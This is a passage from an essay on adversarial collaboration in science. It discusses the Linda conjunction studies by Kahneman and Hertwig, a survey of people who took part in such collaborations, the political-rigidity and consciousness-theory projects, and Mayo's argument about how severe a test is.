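The fourth step makes use of the 15 IQ points. Someone who has just explained away an unwelcome result has to test that explanation with an experiment that could contradict it.

For the first study, Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought could only mean women who were both. He predicted that the conjunction effect would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Each student estimated the number of women for only one of the descriptions, and also for an unrelated item, high school teachers. The effect remained. The group suspected that the unrelated item had influenced the answers, so Hertwig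 proposed leaving it out, and the effect vanished for his wording. Kahneman thought that people judging a single description in isolation had been more analytical than usual. He proposed adding five unrelated items, and the effect came back. The students' average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, were:

| Description | One unrelated item | None | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
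| Bank tellers "and" active feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" active feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In their separate discussions, Kahneman wrote that two of the three experiments had refuted the idea that the word "and" caused the effect, but that the one without unrelated items had completely surprised him. Hertwig replied that a researcher can apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the unrelated items. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one of the causes, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome the habit of judging by resemblance.

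Twenty years later, other researchers used the test that Kahneman and Hertwig had both accepted, and made the dispute a little clearer. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found the conjunction effect for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but no effect for James, a second character from the original study.

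Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented their method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) published a few months later acknowledges that the psychologist Edwin Locke had already run a similar collaboration with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### What twenty-nine collaborators reported

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had tried adversarial collaboration what they thought of it. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

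One question was whether "either of you" had shifted their beliefs by the end. About 34% said yes (ten people), 24% said no (seven), and 41% gave a complicated answer (twelve). Some of those twelve said the studies had shown when each side's theory held, and one objected that scientists' beliefs are irrelevant to science. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% may include people who thought only their opponent had shifted, so it doesn't show how many changed their own minds.

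Nobody said the results favoured the opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. If one side had clearly won some of these disputes, we would expect somebody on the losing side to say so. Isch and colleagues suggest that losers may have been less willing to answer, that motivated reasoning may survive under an agreed protocol, or that these projects seldom produce a clear winner. The arbiters' comments favour the last explanation. One arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but thought no result so far had justified it, because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

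All 29 respondents came from projects that had ended in publication or were close to it. Isch and colleagues knew of one abandoned project, and others probably failed without anyone hearing of them, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. So the reports that conflict was mostly absent or minor, and that 27 participants would do it again, come from people for whom it went well. They also had to recall their earlier beliefs, and Tetlock had found that experts misremember theirs.

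A project can avoid that last problem by recording participants' confidence as it goes along. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the competing claims from the published dispute, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the same group was also a minority where they lived.

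After the camps saw these results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. That is better evidence of updating than anything in the survey, although convergence alone doesn't show whether one camp gave way or both moved. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the project with a collaboration that had no AI, so we can't tell how much the language models contributed. They suggest that an AI tool can make such a project easier to start, and can make the process seem fairer because neither side supplied the tool. Starting does seem to be a problem. When Kahneman proposed a collaboration to two friends who had attacked a paper of his, they refused at first, one of them because a controversy would be more interesting.

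### Which side of politics is more rigid?

Political psychologists have argued for decades about who is most reluctant to change their beliefs. Some say conservatives, some say extremists on both sides, and some say that no political group is more rigid than another. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

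The researchers began by listing 44 ways earlier studies had measured rigidity. Each researcher rated every measure separately, and the group discarded any that at least one of them thought flawed or biased towards one side. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The researchers also wrote political statements in matched pairs. For example, one statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its partner was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants saw one statement from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read a short report of research supporting it, and rated it again. An arbiter who had taken no side in the debate did all the analysis.

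Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, they moved by 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views moved slightly less than moderates. After combining the studies, Bowes and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of conservatism reduced the movement by a point or less, and each standard deviation of extremism by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

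The researchers agree about these numbers but not about what they mean. Those who expected conservatives to be more rigid can point out that the difference was in the same direction in both studies, and those who expected no difference can reply that it was tiny. They had deliberately not agreed beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter, which omits a large part of the 2001 protocol's second step, where participants say in advance how they would interpret unwelcome results. If they had set a threshold of, say, five points, one side would have had to admit that its prediction had failed.

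The study also measures rigidity by how little people change their views, but someone who moves 20 points after reading a few sentences about a single study may be moving too far. The small difference between liberals and conservatives therefore can't show which group updated better.

Even so, all the researchers accept that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unwarranted. Some earlier studies reported much larger effects, and Bowes and colleagues suspect this may be partly because the measures favoured one side.

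### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, a group of neuroscientists, set firmer terms for its test of two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this broadcast.

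The leading supporters of both theories helped design the experiment. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. It included pass and fail criteria and an agreed interpretation of each outcome. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

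In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods. The theories differ on what the brain does while a picture stays on the screen. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture lasted, with areas there staying in synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted a short burst at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

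Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, so integrated information theory passed that test. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony, which the theory's supporters had marked as a critical prediction. At the front, they found the burst when the picture appeared but not when it vanished. In 34 patients who already had electrodes in their brains, none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal areas showed both bursts. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect the pattern.

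The article has three separate discussions, one by the neutral researchers and one by each theory's supporters. Ferrante and colleagues give no verdict and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, reports that workspace supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data. Lucia Melloni, who helped lead the project, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science & Better Scientists* (2024) that such a project can succeed without a theory's supporters changing their minds.

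Other people may still need to change their views. Suppose an observer gave each theory a probability of 0.3 and left 0.4 for all the others. Suppose also that, given the failed predictions, the results were only 20% likely under either theory but 50% likely under the others. The observer should then lower each of the two theories to about 0.19 and raise the rest to about 0.63. The two theories are still equally probable, but both have lost more than a third of their probability. Not every rival would gain, though, because some share the failed predictions, as Ferrante and colleagues point out.

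The experiment tested claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged in their report that supporters of either theory could revise those claims and keep the mathematical or computational idea at its centre. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

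### How severe the test was

Two opponents can agree on a poor test. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, the philosopher of science Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. This means the data fit the claim and the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false.

Suppose a referee and an author can agree to test a programme in either forty schools or eight. If the programme produces a worthwhile gain, they would detect it 90% of the time with forty schools but only 30% of the time with eight. If it does nothing, they would find a gain by chance 5% of the time in either case. The author begins 80% confident that the programme produces a worthwhile gain, and the study finds none. With forty schools, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, and his confidence should fall to about 30%. With eight schools, it is 0.70/0.95, and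 he should still be about 75% confident. After the smaller study, the two would still reasonably disagree almost as much as before.

The consciousness experiment tested some predictions more severely than others. Ferrante and colleagues had hundreds of electrodes at the front of the brain, so the missing second burst is hard to attribute to the equipment. But they had only twelve in the early visual areas where they looked for lasting synchrony, so that part of the electrode evidence against integrated information theory is weaker.

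Opponents may also agree on a test that has little to do with their main disagreement. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe a collaboration to test three theories of consciousness, for which they are still collecting data. They warn that designing experiments on which every theory has a prediction can push researchers towards side issues. In one of their experiments, supporters of the theory under test confidently predict that a hidden target will reappear sooner if people look towards it. Supporters of the other two theories expect the same result or no difference, but with little confidence, so a success for the first theory would do the others little harm. The researchers therefore plan to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and to weight each prediction by the confidence its supporters stated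 beforehand.

Mayo's standard is stricter than asking whether the data are more probable if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the programme did nothing and the author tried twenty independent comparison groups, each with a 5% chance of showing a misleading gain. The gain he reports may fit his claim far better than it fits the alternative, but his search had a 64% chance of finding at least one such gain anyway. A Bayesian can reply that the referee should ask how probable his report was, given how he searched, as she would with any filtered evidence. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/0.64, about 1.6. Under both approaches, she should discount the report, provided she knows about the other nineteen groups.

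Mayo disagrees with Bayesians who think that, once the data are in, the severity of a test makes no difference to the evidence. Mayo (2025) proposes that researchers who report Bayes factors (likelihood ratios for whole hypotheses) should add an assessment of severity. She has also invited three of her Bayesian critics to an adversarial collaboration on the question.

### What opponents add when nobody converts

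Many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Rubin (2025) argues that this may help readers judge how severe a test was in Mayo's sense, but not in Popper's. Preregistration would stop the author from choosing among twenty comparison groups afterwards, but he could still preregister a comparison he expects to favour the programme. Stephen Ceci and colleagues, whom Mayo quotes with approval, point out that these reforms don't require a research team to include someone who disagrees.

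Kahneman thinks bias enters when researchers choose which experiment to run, because they intuitively pick the ones likely to support their view. An opponent can improve the study at this stage by pushing for experiments that might contradict it. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed, and he came to think this was a good outcome. If neither side is going to concede, it is useful for everyone else to learn where both theories are weak.

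The survey by Isch and colleagues gives this some support. Arbiters described watching each team propose methods that, without an opponent, would have led to confident and contradictory results. One participant found that an analytical decision by their own team had partly caused a drastic contradiction with the existing model. Most participants thought the joint paper was better than their usual work, and none thought it worse. However, people may overrate a paper that took unusual effort, and nobody has yet compared the quality of such papers using a more objective measure. Bowes and colleagues suggest testing whether adversarial collaborations, like many replications, find smaller effects than the same researchers had reported separately.

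The method is slow and suits only a well-defined disagreement between people who can work together. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition, spent six or seven years on a joint paper about when to trust it. They agreed on three conditions and became close friends, but they kept their opposite attitudes to experts.

When a dispute between a referee and an author depends on a fact that nobody knows yet, as with the forty schools, an editor could suggest a joint study instead of another round of letters. He can't ask for one every time they disagree. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman hoped that editors would one day require such studies.

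A less demanding option is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the methods and accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. Isch and colleagues recommend combining this with adversarial collaboration, partly because journals might otherwise reject the modest results these collaborations tend to produce. A referee of a registered report can't mark down the methods because she dislikes the result, since there is no result yet. If the schools in the study volunteered, she can also object while the author still has time to choose them by lot.
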